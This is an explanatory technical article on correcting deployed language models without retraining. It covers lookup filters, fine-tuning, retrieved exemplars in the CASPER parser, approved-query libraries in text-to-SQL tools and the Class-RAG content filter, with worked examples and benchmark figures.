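# Correcting a deployed language model with examples and written fixes instead of retraining

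## What it means to fix a model that is already in use

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Developers normally train a model before they release it, and users then find inputs for which the output is wrong or unacceptable. Retraining on better data is the thorough remedy, but it can be slow. *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code* (Yang and Lo, 2024) cites a code-writing model with 2.7 billion weights that took six weeks to train on eight graphics processors. A hotfix corrects a model already in use without retraining it. Some hotfixes are stored text, such as an example of the right output, a rule or a piece of feedback. Software retrieves this text and shows it to the model whenever a similar input arrives.

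Makers of voice assistants faced the problem early, and one of their errors is simple enough to follow through several repairs. *AutoNLU* (Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues, 2021) includes part of a list of requests that a Facebook assistant had parsed wrongly. "Play baby shark" tops the list with 57 occurrences. The assistant parses each request into an intent (comparable to a function call) and slots (comparable to the function's arguments). The annotators expected the intent PLAY_MEDIA with "baby shark" as a media title, presumably because people who ask for Baby Shark want the video. The model produced PLAY_MUSIC, with "baby shark" as a music track. It made the same mistake with "play wheels on the bus".

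### Filters, patterns and fine-tuning

The quickest repair is an exact-match filter, which checks each request against a table before the model runs. If the table has an entry for "play baby shark", the filter returns the stored parse and skips the model. Each fix adds one line to the table, takes effect immediately and cannot affect any other request. *Controllable Semantic Parsing via Retrieval Augmentation* (Pasupat, Zhang and Guu, 2021) describes "hotfix" filters as a common way to handle problem queries in industrial parsers. Amazon offered a similar guarantee to outside developers for its voice assistant, Alexa. According to *Just ASK* (2017), the Alexa toolkit pairs statistical models with a deterministic recognizer that covers every sample utterance a developer has supplied.

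The filter fails on the first paraphrase. "Put on baby shark" is not in the table, so it goes to the model and comes back as a music track. A team can keep adding lines, but the table will never cover every paraphrase.

Amazon filled the table automatically for Alexa. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, searched three months of logs for customers who had failed with one wording and succeeded with another, such as "play maj and dragons" followed by "play imagine dragons". A database then swapped the first wording for the second before the parser ran. The team refreshed the database daily and dropped any rewrite that did significantly worse than the original. In live tests the defect rate fell by more than 30%, with about twelve wins for every loss, and *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational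 AI* (2022) reports a similar reduction (up to 31.22%) from a later version in six languages. Lookup can therefore fix many failures, at least for requests that many people make and rephrase, but it can't fix a request that nobody has rephrased yet.

A hand-written regular expression, a search pattern that can match many different strings, covers more wordings. The pattern `(play|put on).*baby shark` accepts any request in which "play" or "put on" comes somewhere before "baby shark". It correctly catches "put on baby shark" and "play the baby shark video", but it also catches "don't play baby shark again" and "play baby shark on spotify", where the user does want the music track. It misses "play the shark song", and a pattern loose enough to include that request will also match requests for other songs about sharks. Commercial platforms offer intermediate options. *Chatbot for fitness management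 using IBM Watson* (2021), for example, describes fuzzy matching in IBM's Watson Assistant alongside exact and pattern-based matching, but fuzzy matching only tolerates differences in form and does not take meaning into account. Ponnusamy and colleagues rejected hand-written rules for Alexa because they did not scale, were prone to error and became outdated. Sethi and colleagues had only a small set of rules for must-pass requests, but they still needed a separate bug category for rules whose parse contradicted the annotators'.

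Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on new examples. Developers need corrected examples whether they fine-tune or retrain on a larger dataset, and Sethi and colleagues compared two ways of supplying them for 1,207 misparsed requests. The first added five copies of each request, with its correct parse, to the training data. The second turned each request into a template and filled it with other values, so that "Please call mom" also yielded "Please call dad". The original model parsed 5.5% of the 1,207 requests correctly, compared with 95.8% after training with exact copies and 70.6% with templates. The model was tested on the same requests it had been trained on, so the 95.8% mostly reflects memorization. With exact copies, accuracy on a random sample of production traffic also rose, from 93.9% to 95.4%. On a crowd-sourced test it fell from 90.9% to 90.4%, which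 the team traced mainly to inconsistent labels. Some templates produced nonsense, and linguists had to check the generated examples.

A worse problem is forgetting. Pasupat and colleagues took a parser that had never been trained on requests about alarms and fine-tuned it on a small set of them. Its accuracy rose on alarms but fell on the other kinds of request. Mixing the original training data back in solved this, but many developers don't have that data. Yang and Lo point out, for example, that the training data of CodeGen, the code model they studied, is not public.

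Some large language models seem to forget more than others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists one study in which continual fine-tuning lowered scores by about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and another in which some models degraded sharply while others barely changed. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) reports that forgetting is worst when training updates all the weights. Much of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on whole tasks, often several in a row. A few dozen corrections about nursery songs would probably do less harm, but it is hard to tell from these studies how much less.

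Even when average accuracy holds, individual answers change. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, use the term "negative flip" for an answer that was right under the old model and wrong under the new one. They trained BERT, a small language model, on four classification tasks, then trained it again, changing only the random seed. Accuracy shifted by less than one percentage point on each task, yet between 2.3% and 4.2% of the answers flipped from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, also found negative flips across updates of newer open models with seven to nine billion weights. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

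These updates replace one whole model with another, and a small repair should disturb less. But *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips where the overall gain from an update was smaller. That should worry anyone who plans to fine-tune to fix one bug, because a repair to "play baby shark", for example, brings almost no overall gain.

### Storing the correction and showing it to the model

The fourth repair changes the model's input and leaves its weights alone. Developers store an exemplar, which pairs the request "play baby shark" with its correct parse, in an editable library. When a new request arrives, software searches the library for similar requests and adds the closest exemplars to the model's input alongside the new request. The model then produces its parse from all of that text.

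The search relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a separate model computes it in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom divides by their lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. With three invented ones, suppose the new request "put on baby shark for the kids" has the embedding (2, 2, 1), and the library holds three exemplars:

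| Stored request | Stored parse | Embedding | Similarity to the new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| play baby shark | PLAY_MEDIA, title "baby shark" | (6, 7, 6) | 0.97 |
| play my running playlist | PLAY_MUSIC, playlist "running" | (2, 3, 6) | 0.76 |
| wake me at seven | CREATE_ALARM, time "seven" | (2, −2, 1) | 0.11 |

For the first row, the products add up to 12 + 14 + 6 = 32 and the lengths are 3 and 11, so the cosine similarity is 32/33, or about 0.97. If the software retrieves every exemplar that scores above 0.9, the model receives the Baby Shark exemplar followed by the new request. The exact-match filter missed this paraphrase, but retrieval supplies the correction without anyone having written a rule for "put on".

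Correcting a deployed model with examples or written fixes depends on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to follow examples or instructions in its input with its weights unchanged. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveys systems that choose new examples for each query, and finds that they do substantially better than systems with hand-picked or random ones. One such system is CASPER, a parser that Pasupat and colleagues trained to use the examples it retrieves. But it is still largely unclear why in-context learning works, according to Luo and colleagues, and it can be brittle. The format and order of the examples affect the result, and models tend to favour answers near the end of the input.

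A stored exemplar is weaker than a filter in that it only makes the right output more likely, while a filter guarantees its output. The exemplar also adds a search and some extra text to each request. A high similarity score doesn't mean that a correction applies. "Play baby shark on spotify" would probably score high against the first exemplar, much as it matched the regular expression. The model still writes the parse, so it may choose the music track because of the word "spotify", or it may copy the exemplar. Many systems therefore put a component called a gate in front of the model to decide whether a fix applies. The simplest gate is a threshold like the 0.9 above. SERAC, a system from 2022, trains a classifier instead.

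### Scope, reach and spillover

The scope of a fix is the set of inputs whose output it should change. For the Baby Shark fix, that includes the original request and its paraphrases. It also includes implied cases, which are not rewordings but whose correct output follows from the fix. For example, if "baby shark" names a video, then "queue baby shark after this cartoon" should go to the video queue. Whether "play wheels on the bus" is in scope depends on what the developers intended. It is in scope if they meant all nursery songs that have popular videos, but not if they meant only this title. The stored exemplar doesn't show which they meant.

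Reach is how much of its scope a fix actually corrects beyond the exact input. Spillover is whatever it changes outside the scope. To measure them, developers need four groups of test requests:

| Group | Example | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input | "play baby shark" | PLAY_MEDIA |
| Paraphrases | "put on baby shark for the kids" | PLAY_MEDIA |
| Implied cases | "queue baby shark after this cartoon" | the video queue |
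| Unrelated inputs | "how much time is left", "play baby shark on spotify" | the same parse as before |

The last group needs near misses as well as distant requests, because near misses are where a similarity search is likely to go wrong.

Accuracy on the fixed input is the easiest figure to obtain and the least informative, because the exact-match filter scores 100% on it without correcting any other input. To measure a fix's effect on the second and third groups, the developers have to know what the model did before the fix. Suppose the model parsed 6 of 20 paraphrases correctly at first, and parses those 6 and 11 more correctly after the fix. Its accuracy is now 85%, but the fix corrected 11 of the 14 paraphrases the model had parsed wrongly, or 79%.

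Accuracy alone can hide most of the damage a repair does on unrelated inputs. Suppose a model parsed 940 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests correctly before a repair and 935 after it. That loss of half a percentage point could mean 5 negative flips, or 15 negative flips and 10 lucky improvements. In the second case, Xie and colleagues would report a negative flip rate of 1.5%, because they divide by all the test inputs. Sheng and Lu divide only by the inputs the old model got right, which gives 1.6%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), which deals with outputs such as parses, divides the flip rate by the new model's error rate. That comes to 15 out of 65, so the repair introduced 23% of the remaining errors.

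The four repairs differ in where spillover can occur. An exact-match filter causes none if the stored parse is right. A regular expression can misfire only on strings that it matches, and an exemplar can change the output only for requests that retrieve it. Developers can log the requests affected by either one and read them. After fine-tuning, any request may have changed, so developers can only check a sample.

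### Other things called hotfixes

The term "hot fix" comes from software maintenance, where it has had two meanings. *Hot Fixing Software* (Hanna, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reviews 91 articles and proposes separate terms for them. A hot fix is an unplanned improvement to a time-critical problem in a system in production, while a hot patch updates a program without stopping it. An exemplar added to a library is a hot patch, and usually a hot fix too. Hanna and colleagues stress that a hot fix trades quality for speed, because it has to hide the symptom quickly without breaking the system, and correctness under all conditions matters less.

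Yang and Lo applied the term "hotfix" to code models and broadened its meaning. Their "online" hotfixes change the prompt while the model keeps running. Their "offline" hotfixes are small trained add-ons that take effect after a restart. The best-known kind, LoRA, freezes the existing weights and trains a few small matrices beside them. The add-on for a model with two billion weights was 13.9 MB, and training one for a smaller model took as little as five minutes on one graphics processor. Model editing, in the narrow sense, changes some of the existing weights so that a chosen fact comes out differently. Offline hotfixes and model editing both store the correction as numbers, which people can't read or reword as they can a stored example.

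In Yang and Lo's experiments, trained add-ons worked better than prompting at getting CodeGen to write the repaired version of code it had learned with a bug. A one-line comment in the prompt describing the right code increased the amount of repaired code by 13% in the smaller model, while LoRA, one of the trained add-ons, increased it by up to 108%. The prompt didn't include a retrieved example, and the models had only 350 million and 2 billion weights, so the gap may well be smaller for larger models that follow their input more closely. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that text in the prompt will be enough.

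Hot fixes are supposed to last only until the next proper release. Hanna and colleagues cite a study of emergency updates in the Google Play store, which found that these updates often became a permanent part of the app.

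## Retrieved exemplars and the guiding tag

In 2021, Pasupat and colleagues at Google built CASPER, the parser that learned to use retrieved examples, and tried to control how closely it copies them. CASPER does the same job as the Facebook assistant's parser. The team wanted developers to be able to add a new kind of request, override the parse of a problem request, and change the set of labels, all without retraining. They trained and tested it on the English part of MTOP, a public collection of about 22,000 requests to an assistant in 11 domains, such as alarms, messaging and music.

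### From request to parse

CASPER embeds the new request with an off-the-shelf encoder, ranks the library entries by cosine similarity to it, and takes the top five. The library starts out as the training data, about 16,000 requests paired with their parses. There is no similarity threshold, so every request gets five exemplars, even if none is relevant.

Next, CASPER joins the request and the exemplars into one string. With the invented library from the Baby Shark example, the string would begin like this, where the bar and the arrow stand for two separators:

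`put on baby shark for the kids | play baby shark → PLAY_MEDIA, title "baby shark" | play my running playlist → PLAY_MUSIC, playlist "running" | …`

A generator then reads the string and writes a parse. The generator is T5-base, a language model with 220 million weights, which Pasupat and colleagues fine-tuned for this task. It can copy an exemplar's structure, combine parts of several, or ignore them all.

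Accuracy depends heavily on whether the five exemplars have the right structure. Pasupat and colleagues define a parse's template as its intents and slots and how they nest, leaving out the words that fill them. For example, "play baby shark" and "play wheels on the bus" have the same template if both are parsed as requests for media with a title. For 80.8% of the requests in the development set (data kept aside for checking the system), at least one of the five exemplars had the template of the correct parse. The developers also tried a retriever that used the correct parse to return only exemplars with the same template, and accuracy rose from 84.67% to 92.39%. A real retriever wouldn't have access to the correct parse, but the gain of almost eight points shows how much accuracy could improve with better retrieval.

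Exemplars with similar wording can also mislead the model. For "Do you have any reminders for me?", CASPER retrieved "do I have any reminders for today?", where the person to be reminded is "I". It then chose "you" instead of "me", apparently because "you" is in the same position in the new request. T5 without exemplars got this right. Another error came from inconsistent annotation in the library. An annotator had labelled "news updates" as a single phrase in the exemplar, and CASPER copied this for a similar request whose correct parse did not treat it as one.

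### Training with uneven exemplars and numbered labels

A model that always sees excellent exemplars in training may learn to copy them whatever they are. A model that sees poor ones may learn to ignore them. Pasupat and colleagues therefore varied the quality. For each training request they ranked the library, left out any entry with the identical request, and drew five exemplars one at a time. At each draw, the chance of picking the entry in position *j* among those that remained was proportional to

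*p*(1 − *p*)^(*j*−1), with *p* = 0.5.

Each random draw picked the closest remaining entry with a probability of about 1/2, the next with 1/4, and the one after that with 1/8. Only about 30% of lists drawn this way contain exactly the five closest exemplars, and about 3% leave out the closest one. The generator therefore trains on good, middling and poor lists, and can learn from an exemplar's contents whether to follow it. Random draws raised accuracy on the development set modestly, from 84.21% with the top five exemplars every time to 84.67%.

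Frequent labels cause a different problem. The label for making a phone call appears so often in the training data that T5 can memorize when to use it without using the exemplars. This does harm only when a developer adds an exemplar with a label T5 has never seen, because T5 has had little practice at copying labels.

The remedy was to replace the labels with random numbers in half of the training data. PLAY_MEDIA might become 17 in one training item, both in the exemplars and in the correct output, and 63 in the next. Memorizing what 17 means is useless, so the generator has to find the number in the exemplars and copy it. The other half of the data kept the real labels. The developers also trained one version on real labels only and another on numbers only:

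| System | Ordinary test requests | New domain, added only at test time |
|---|---|---|
| T5 without exemplars | 85.06% | 5.65% |
| CASPER, real labels only | 86.36% | 39.15% |
| CASPER, half real and half numbered | 85.54% | 43.90% |
| CASPER, numbered labels only | 80.85% | 53.79% |

Versions that relied more on copying did better on new labels but worse on familiar requests. Copying is also limited because, for almost 10% of the development requests, the correct parse contains a label that appears in none of the five exemplars. A model that can only copy labels can't produce that label except by luck.

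### Adding a new domain

For the right-hand column of the table, Pasupat and colleagues left one domain out of training, then added 100 random examples from it to the library at test time. They did this for alarms, calls, events, messaging and music in turn, and averaged the results. T5 has no library, so it could not learn the new labels. It scored almost zero on every domain except calls, where it scored 24.92% because some reminder requests in its training data contain a call ("Delete reminder to call husband").

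CASPER averaged 43.90% without a visible drop in performance elsewhere. On the domains it already handled, it scored 83.87%, about a point higher than T5. One trained model could also serve several clients, each with its own library.

Accuracy varied widely around that average, though, with CASPER parsing 68% of the new event requests correctly but only 8% of the music requests. Music was the hardest of the five domains even for a model trained on all the data, but that alone can't explain such a low figure. The version trained on numbered labels reached 34% on music, which suggests that CASPER did poorly partly because it failed to copy unfamiliar labels.

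Training on the same 100 examples also worked much better than retrieving them. When they were available during training, T5 reached 70.70% on the new domains and CASPER reached 72.74%. In a separate test on alarms, T5 overtook CASPER after fine-tuning had processed 512 examples, which is only four updates of 128 examples each. The library is therefore useful more for its speed and for leaving the weights unchanged than for its accuracy. A developer can add an exemplar, see its effect immediately and remove it.

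### The guiding tag

Numbered labels make the generator rely on exemplars for every request. Pasupat and colleagues also wanted to make it follow the exemplars more closely for chosen requests, such as sensitive ones or ones the parser keeps getting wrong. For these requests, they place a guiding tag, the word PLATINUM, before each exemplar.

The generator has to learn what the tag PLATINUM means through training. The developers made extra training items in which every exemplar had the same template as the correct parse, and they put PLATINUM before each exemplar. The ordinary items, which mixed good and bad exemplars, did not contain the word. The generator could therefore learn that exemplars marked PLATINUM have the right structure and that it only has to fill in the words. Given "put on baby shark for the kids" and a tagged Baby Shark exemplar, it should write PLAY_MEDIA and take the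 title from the new request.

They tested the tag on two sets of requests. In the first, every exemplar had the template of the correct parse. In the second, the exemplars were simply the five that CASPER would normally retrieve. Both rows below come from the same model, averaged over three training runs:

| | Exemplars that all fit | Exemplars as normally retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tag | 89.26% | 83.91% |
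| With the tag | 93.02% | 80.58% |

The tag raised accuracy by 3.76 points on requests that the exemplars fitted and lowered it by 3.33 points on ordinary requests. The additional training data alone doesn't explain the gain, because a model trained on the same data without the tag reached only 90.74% on the requests that the exemplars fitted.

The model can still produce a wrong parse when given tagged exemplars. Even when every exemplar fitted, 2.3% of the tagged parses had a different template from the exemplars, and another 4.7% had the right template but the wrong words in it.

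### When the tag pays

A developer who plans to use the tag needs to know how often the exemplars have to fit. Let *f* be the share of tagged requests whose exemplars fit. If the tag gains 3.76 points on those and loses 3.33 on the others, it pays when

3.76 × *f* > 3.33 × (1 − *f*),

which means that *f* must exceed 3.33 / 7.09, or about 47%.

The true threshold is higher, because the calculation treats the ordinary requests as if none had fitting exemplars, when 80.8% of them had at least one. The tag still lowered accuracy on the ordinary requests. If one fitting exemplar out of five counts as a fit, the tag causes a loss at a fit rate of 80.8%, so the break-even rate must be higher than that.

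If all five exemplars must fit, as they did in the first set, the 47% threshold is best read as a minimum. Nobody has published how many ordinary requests meet that standard, but any that do will offset some of the losses on the rest. If 30% of them did and gained the full 3.76 points, the other 70% must have lost an average of 6.4 points to produce the overall loss of 3.33. The threshold would then be 6.4 / (6.4 + 3.76), or 63%. Adding the tag whenever the exemplars have about an even chance of fitting will therefore probably do harm.

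Two further examples show what can happen when they don't fit. Pasupat and colleagues gave a model trained with the tag some exemplars that were plainly wrong for the request:

- The request was "call Nicholas and Natasha", and a tagged exemplar asked how to make chicken spaghetti. The model produced a search for recipes with Nicholas and Natasha as the ingredients.
- The request asked for the address where James works, and a tagged exemplar set an alarm for 6h35. The model did not invent a time, since the request contained none. But it still produced a command to create an alarm, with James's location inside it.

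Later software could at least reject an alarm that has no time, but the recipe search is well formed, so the software couldn't detect the mistake from its structure.

Pasupat and colleagues proposed using the tag for hotfixes. Developers would keep a list of known problem requests with their correct parses. If the similarity score showed that a new request was close enough to one of them, CASPER would use that exemplar with the tag. They did not test this. In their test with fitting exemplars, they selected the exemplars using the correct parse, which isn't available for a live request. A live system has only the wording, which makes "play baby shark on spotify" look like a match. The 93.02% is therefore what the tag can achieve if the gate has correctly decided where to apply it.

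Another experiment, which simulated a change in the label scheme, comes closer to live use because a simple rule decided when to add the tag. The developers merged ten pairs of similar labels in the training data, so that a request to look up a reminder, for example, had the same intent as a request to look up an event. At test time they restored the distinctions and replaced the whole library with exemplars that carried the restored labels. CASPER added the tag whenever it retrieved an exemplar with one of the affected labels.

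T5 had no access to the new scheme, and its accuracy fell from 83.27% to 69.59%. On the new scheme, CASPER scored 81.21% without the tag and 81.56% with it, so exemplars alone account for nearly all of the recovery. The tag added 0.35 points, which is not much more than the standard deviation between training runs (about 0.2 points for each system). The tag added 1.2 points for a version trained only on real labels, presumably because that version had less training in copying.

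Restoring the ten distinctions also affected about 2,500 labels in the library, which someone would have to correct in a real migration. In this case, exemplars mostly overrode what the generator learned in training (its prior), but the experiment didn't test what a handful of fixes can do.

All these scores are dated. T5-base is tiny by current standards, and it had to learn from scratch how to use exemplars. Current general-purpose models follow examples and instructions without such training, so neither the 43.90% nor the break-even point should be assumed to apply to them. But an instruction to follow an example closely still helps only if the example fits.

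### Approved queries in database tools

By 2025 and 2026, commercial tools that answer questions about a company's data used the same basic design. An employee types a question, and a language model translates it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model may write valid SQL and still get the answer wrong, because it lacks the company's definitions of its terms. Databricks' *Tune Genie Agent quality* gives the example of a sales team's "open pipeline". The correct query counts only deals that the team has tagged as pipeline and that aren't closed, but this definition isn't in the question.

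Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* describes a library of fixes for Cortex Analyst, the company's question-answering tool. Each fix pairs a question, such as "What was the profit from California last month?", with the SQL query that answers it, and can also record who verified the query and when. When a user asks a similar question, Cortex Analyst uses the stored query to write a new one and identifies the entry it used in its response, so developers can trace a bad answer to the fix that caused it. Snowflake warns that inaccurate entries can make the tool's answers worse, much as inconsistent labels did with CASPER.

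Databricks' Genie combines an exemplar library with something closer to a filter. If a question matches a stored one, Genie can run the stored query unchanged. If the question is only similar, Genie writes a new query with the stored one as a guide. Query authors can also leave a blank for a value such as a date or a region. In its standard chat mode, Genie marks an answer as verified if it filled in only the value and kept the rest of such a query exactly as written. This lets users tell an approved calculation from one that the model has adapted. CASPER's output doesn't show this difference.

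Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* says that Genie selects the relevant examples for each question, but it does not explain how. An author can influence the choice by attaching usage guidance, a plain-language note on when the example applies. For the Baby Shark exemplar, the note could specify whether the fix covers one song or all nursery songs. Each example query comes with a single question, so the retriever has to match paraphrases of it. When a customer, IM_01, asked in *Can multiple questions be added to the same sql query* whether a query could have several, a Databricks employee replied that the public guidance points to one.

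Databricks recommends stored queries over written instructions wherever a query would work. General instructions apply to every question, so a badly worded one can affect unrelated answers. Databricks' *Curate an effective Genie Agent* also advises authors to start with a small set and keep it consistent. For example, if an instruction says to round to two decimal places, the stored queries must do the same. Each Genie agent can hold at most 100 items, where each stored query or function counts as one item and the whole block of general instructions counts as one. Microsoft gives similar advice for its data agent in Fabric, where authors can see which examples the agent retrieved for a question and reword them if the wrong ones appear.

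Snowflake and Databricks both suggest new entries so that people don't have to think of every one themselves. Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views* explains how Cortex Analyst proposes up to ten at a time. It looks for frequent questions and queries that no existing entry covers, and leaves out stored SQL that is too simple to be useful. Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent* describes a similar search through popular queries in the customer's workspace. In both tools, a person has to accept a suggestion before it enters the library. Amazon's rewriting system for Alexa didn't have a person approve each fix and relied on the results to expose bad ones. That works when thousands of people make the same request and repeat themselves if it fails, but an employee may never notice that a plausible profit figure is wrong.

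*Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at LinkedIn for a data lake with millions of tables. Its library holds queries that employees had written in code repositories and wikis. Where a query came from code, a language model wrote a description of it, and the software embedded both. When a question arrives, the software retrieves the queries with the most similar meaning but discards any that don't use a table associated with the user or the user's product area. Similarity alone can't identify the right queries, because the same question about click-through rates can need different tables for someone who works on notifications and someone who works on search. The tool had more than 300 weekly users, and expert reviewers judged 53% of its answers on an internal test to be correct or close to correct. That figure is for the whole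 system, so it doesn't isolate what the stored queries contributed.

A single stored query can also produce a more general fix. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* describes a feature that looks for definitions inside approved queries. From the SQL for "How many active users did we have last month?", it can infer how the company defines an active user and suggest a reusable filter with that definition. Later questions about active users can then use the filter, even if they look nothing like the original. Because the filter applies the correction more widely, it does more damage if the definition was right only for the original question. The feature appeared as a preview in December 2025, according to Snowflake's *Optimize existing semantic views or models with verified queries (Preview)* (2025).

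### How much stored queries help

If a test question is already in the library, the tool can copy the answer. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst evaluations* describes a test that prevents this. Before asking the questions, the software makes a temporary copy of the setup and removes from it the approved queries that the team chose for the test. The other entries stay and continue to guide the model.

By default, an evaluation started from a configuration file uses every approved query as a test question, which leaves the library empty during the run. The score therefore measures how well the model does without stored queries. Testing whether an entry helps the model answer paraphrases of it requires a separate comparison of results with and without that entry.

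Researchers have measured the effect of retrieved queries on public benchmarks. In *Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) added one component at a time to a simple system and tested it with four language models on 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases. They counted an answer as correct if the generated query returned the same result as the reference query. They also compared three ways to retrieve examples: by the similarity of the questions, by their similarity after masking database-specific words, and by the structure of the SQL.

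| Model | No examples | Similar question | Similar masked question | Similar SQL structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.74% | 50.07% | 50.65% | 49.80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.32% | 56.06% | 56.84% | 57.11% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.84% | 60.43% | 61.28% | 60.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.28% | 62.58% | 63.69% | 63.49% |

GPT-5.4 with masked questions had the largest gain, 2.41 points, and the cost of the whole run rose from $7.31 to $9.61. GPT-5.4 was also the most accurate of the four models, so these results don't support the idea that stronger models no longer benefit from examples. But searching by the plain question, the method closest to CASPER's, did worse than masking on all four models and slightly lowered DeepSeek's score.

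Other work suggests why. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) found that examples retrieved by question similarity often had SQL with a different structure from the correct query. It attributes this to the words about the subject matter, which dominate the match. Two questions about schools, for example, can look alike even if one asks for a count and the other for the single highest score. Matching on structure instead requires guessing the structure first. *Text2SQL-Flow* (2025) describes a case in which a retrieval method drafted a query and searched for examples that resembled the draft. The draft had missed that the question wanted only one maximum value. The retrieved examples shared that flaw, and the model then produced a wrong query. This is similar to the chicken spaghetti problem but milder, because there was no tag to make the error worse.

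The content of the examples also matters. *OpenSearch-SQL* (2025) reports a gain of 6.4 points over no examples when each stored pair also included the reasoning that led from the question to the query. Plain pairs produced a little over half of that gain. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Lin and colleagues, who built a different system. Adding the reasoning takes little extra work, however, since whoever approves a query usually knows why it is right. *SAFE-SQL* (2025) used examples written by a model instead of by people, and found those with moderate to high similarity to the question most useful.

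These benchmark results probably understate how much approved queries can help a company. The examples that Lin and colleagues retrieved came from databases other than the one being queried, so they could show the form of a good query but not which tables to use or how the company defines an active user. A library of approved queries for the same database provides the tables and the definition too.

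## Building the example library: repairs to content filters

A content filter screens what people send to a model or post on a platform and blocks material that breaks the rules. Like the database tools, it depends on local definitions that aren't in the input. One platform may allow a joke that breaks another's rules, and platforms revise their rules. Developers also discover many gaps only after harmful material gets through, and more gets through until they fix them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *Class-RAG* that retraining typically takes days to weeks. They built a filter at Meta that developers can correct by editing a library, and new entries take effect within minutes to hours. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means adding retrieved text to a model's input.

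### How Class-RAG reaches a verdict

Class-RAG has two sub-libraries of exemplars, one for safe requests and one for unsafe ones. Each exemplar consists of a request, its label and a short explanation of the label. When a new request arrives, the software computes its embedding and finds the two nearest exemplars in each sub-library, using straight-line distance instead of cosine. A version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, fine-tuned for this task, then takes the four exemplars and the new request as input.

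Retrieving two safe and two unsafe exemplars gives the model the closest precedents for both verdicts. If the software took the four nearest exemplars regardless of label, a topic with many unsafe entries could supply four unsafe ones, leaving the model no safe exemplar to compare with a harmless request on that topic. Because the labels are evenly split, the model can't reach a verdict by counting them and has to compare the texts.

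The texts can be very close. One request in the training data describes a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel through delicate tissue. The nearest unsafe exemplar has the same steady hand and scalpel, and the nearest safe one has a surgeon's "confident hand" doing much the same. According to the stored explanation, the unsafe version may trigger or glorify self-harm, but nothing in the wording shows why that wouldn't apply to the safe version too. The training data labels the request unsafe and cites the near-identical unsafe exemplar. As with CASPER and "news updates", the model can learn to copy an arbitrary label from the exemplar with the closest wording.

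For each training request, a larger version of Llama 3 wrote a rationale that cites the exemplars it relies on. Chen and colleagues placed the verdict before the rationale, so the filter learns to write "safe" or "unsafe" first. In live use, the filter stops after that word, and the software uses the probability of "unsafe" as the score. Skipping the rationale saves time, but the filter then gives no reasons for its verdict. Developers can still look up which exemplars it retrieved.

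The original library came from CoPro, the collection of about 61,000 requests used to train the model. Each request belongs to a concept. For each concept, the developers used a clustering algorithm to sort the safe requests into seven groups by their embeddings, and kept the request at the centre of each group. They did the same for the unsafe requests. The resulting library had 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe exemplars, about 12% of the collection.

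### What adding exemplars achieved

Class-RAG produces a score, so developers have to choose the threshold above which it blocks a request. Precision is the share of blocked requests that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe requests that the filter blocks. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarizes the filter in one number. A common way to calculate it is

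AUPRC ≈ Σ (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) × *P*ₙ,

where *P*ₙ and *R*ₙ are the precision and recall when the filter blocks the *n* requests with the highest scores. Suppose five requests, from the highest score to the lowest, are unsafe, safe, unsafe, safe and safe. Blocking only the first gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. To catch the other unsafe request, the filter must block three, which lowers precision to 2/3. The area is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking scores roughly the share of requests that are unsafe.

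Class-RAG and a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned without retrieval both scored 1.000 on CoPro's own test requests, which left no room for improvement. Chen and colleagues also altered the spelling of the requests in eight ways, for example with capitals, typos and stray spaces. Class-RAG averaged 0.938 across the clean requests and the eight altered versions, and the model without retrieval averaged 0.908.

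They then tried I2P++, which mixes unsafe requests with ordinary photo captions that they assumed to be safe. Here Class-RAG did badly with its original library, scoring 0.229 on clean inputs. Without retraining the model, the team added 1,691 exemplars taken from I2P++ and from a smaller collection called Unsafe Diffusion, and the score rose to 0.791. They also tested smaller additions:

| Exemplars added | Clean inputs | Average over clean and altered inputs |
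|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 |

The first 212 examples account for 60% of the rise in the average. But the gains had not levelled off, since the last doubling of the number of examples added 0.100, more than the previous two combined.

With the full library, the average also rose with the number of exemplars given to the model for each request, from 0.303 with none to 0.632 with two, 0.677 with the usual four, 0.715 with six and 0.721 with eight. On clean inputs two exemplars did as well as four (0.795 and 0.791), so the second pair helped mainly with altered spellings. Each additional exemplar adds computation to every check, whereas a larger library needs little extra storage or search time.

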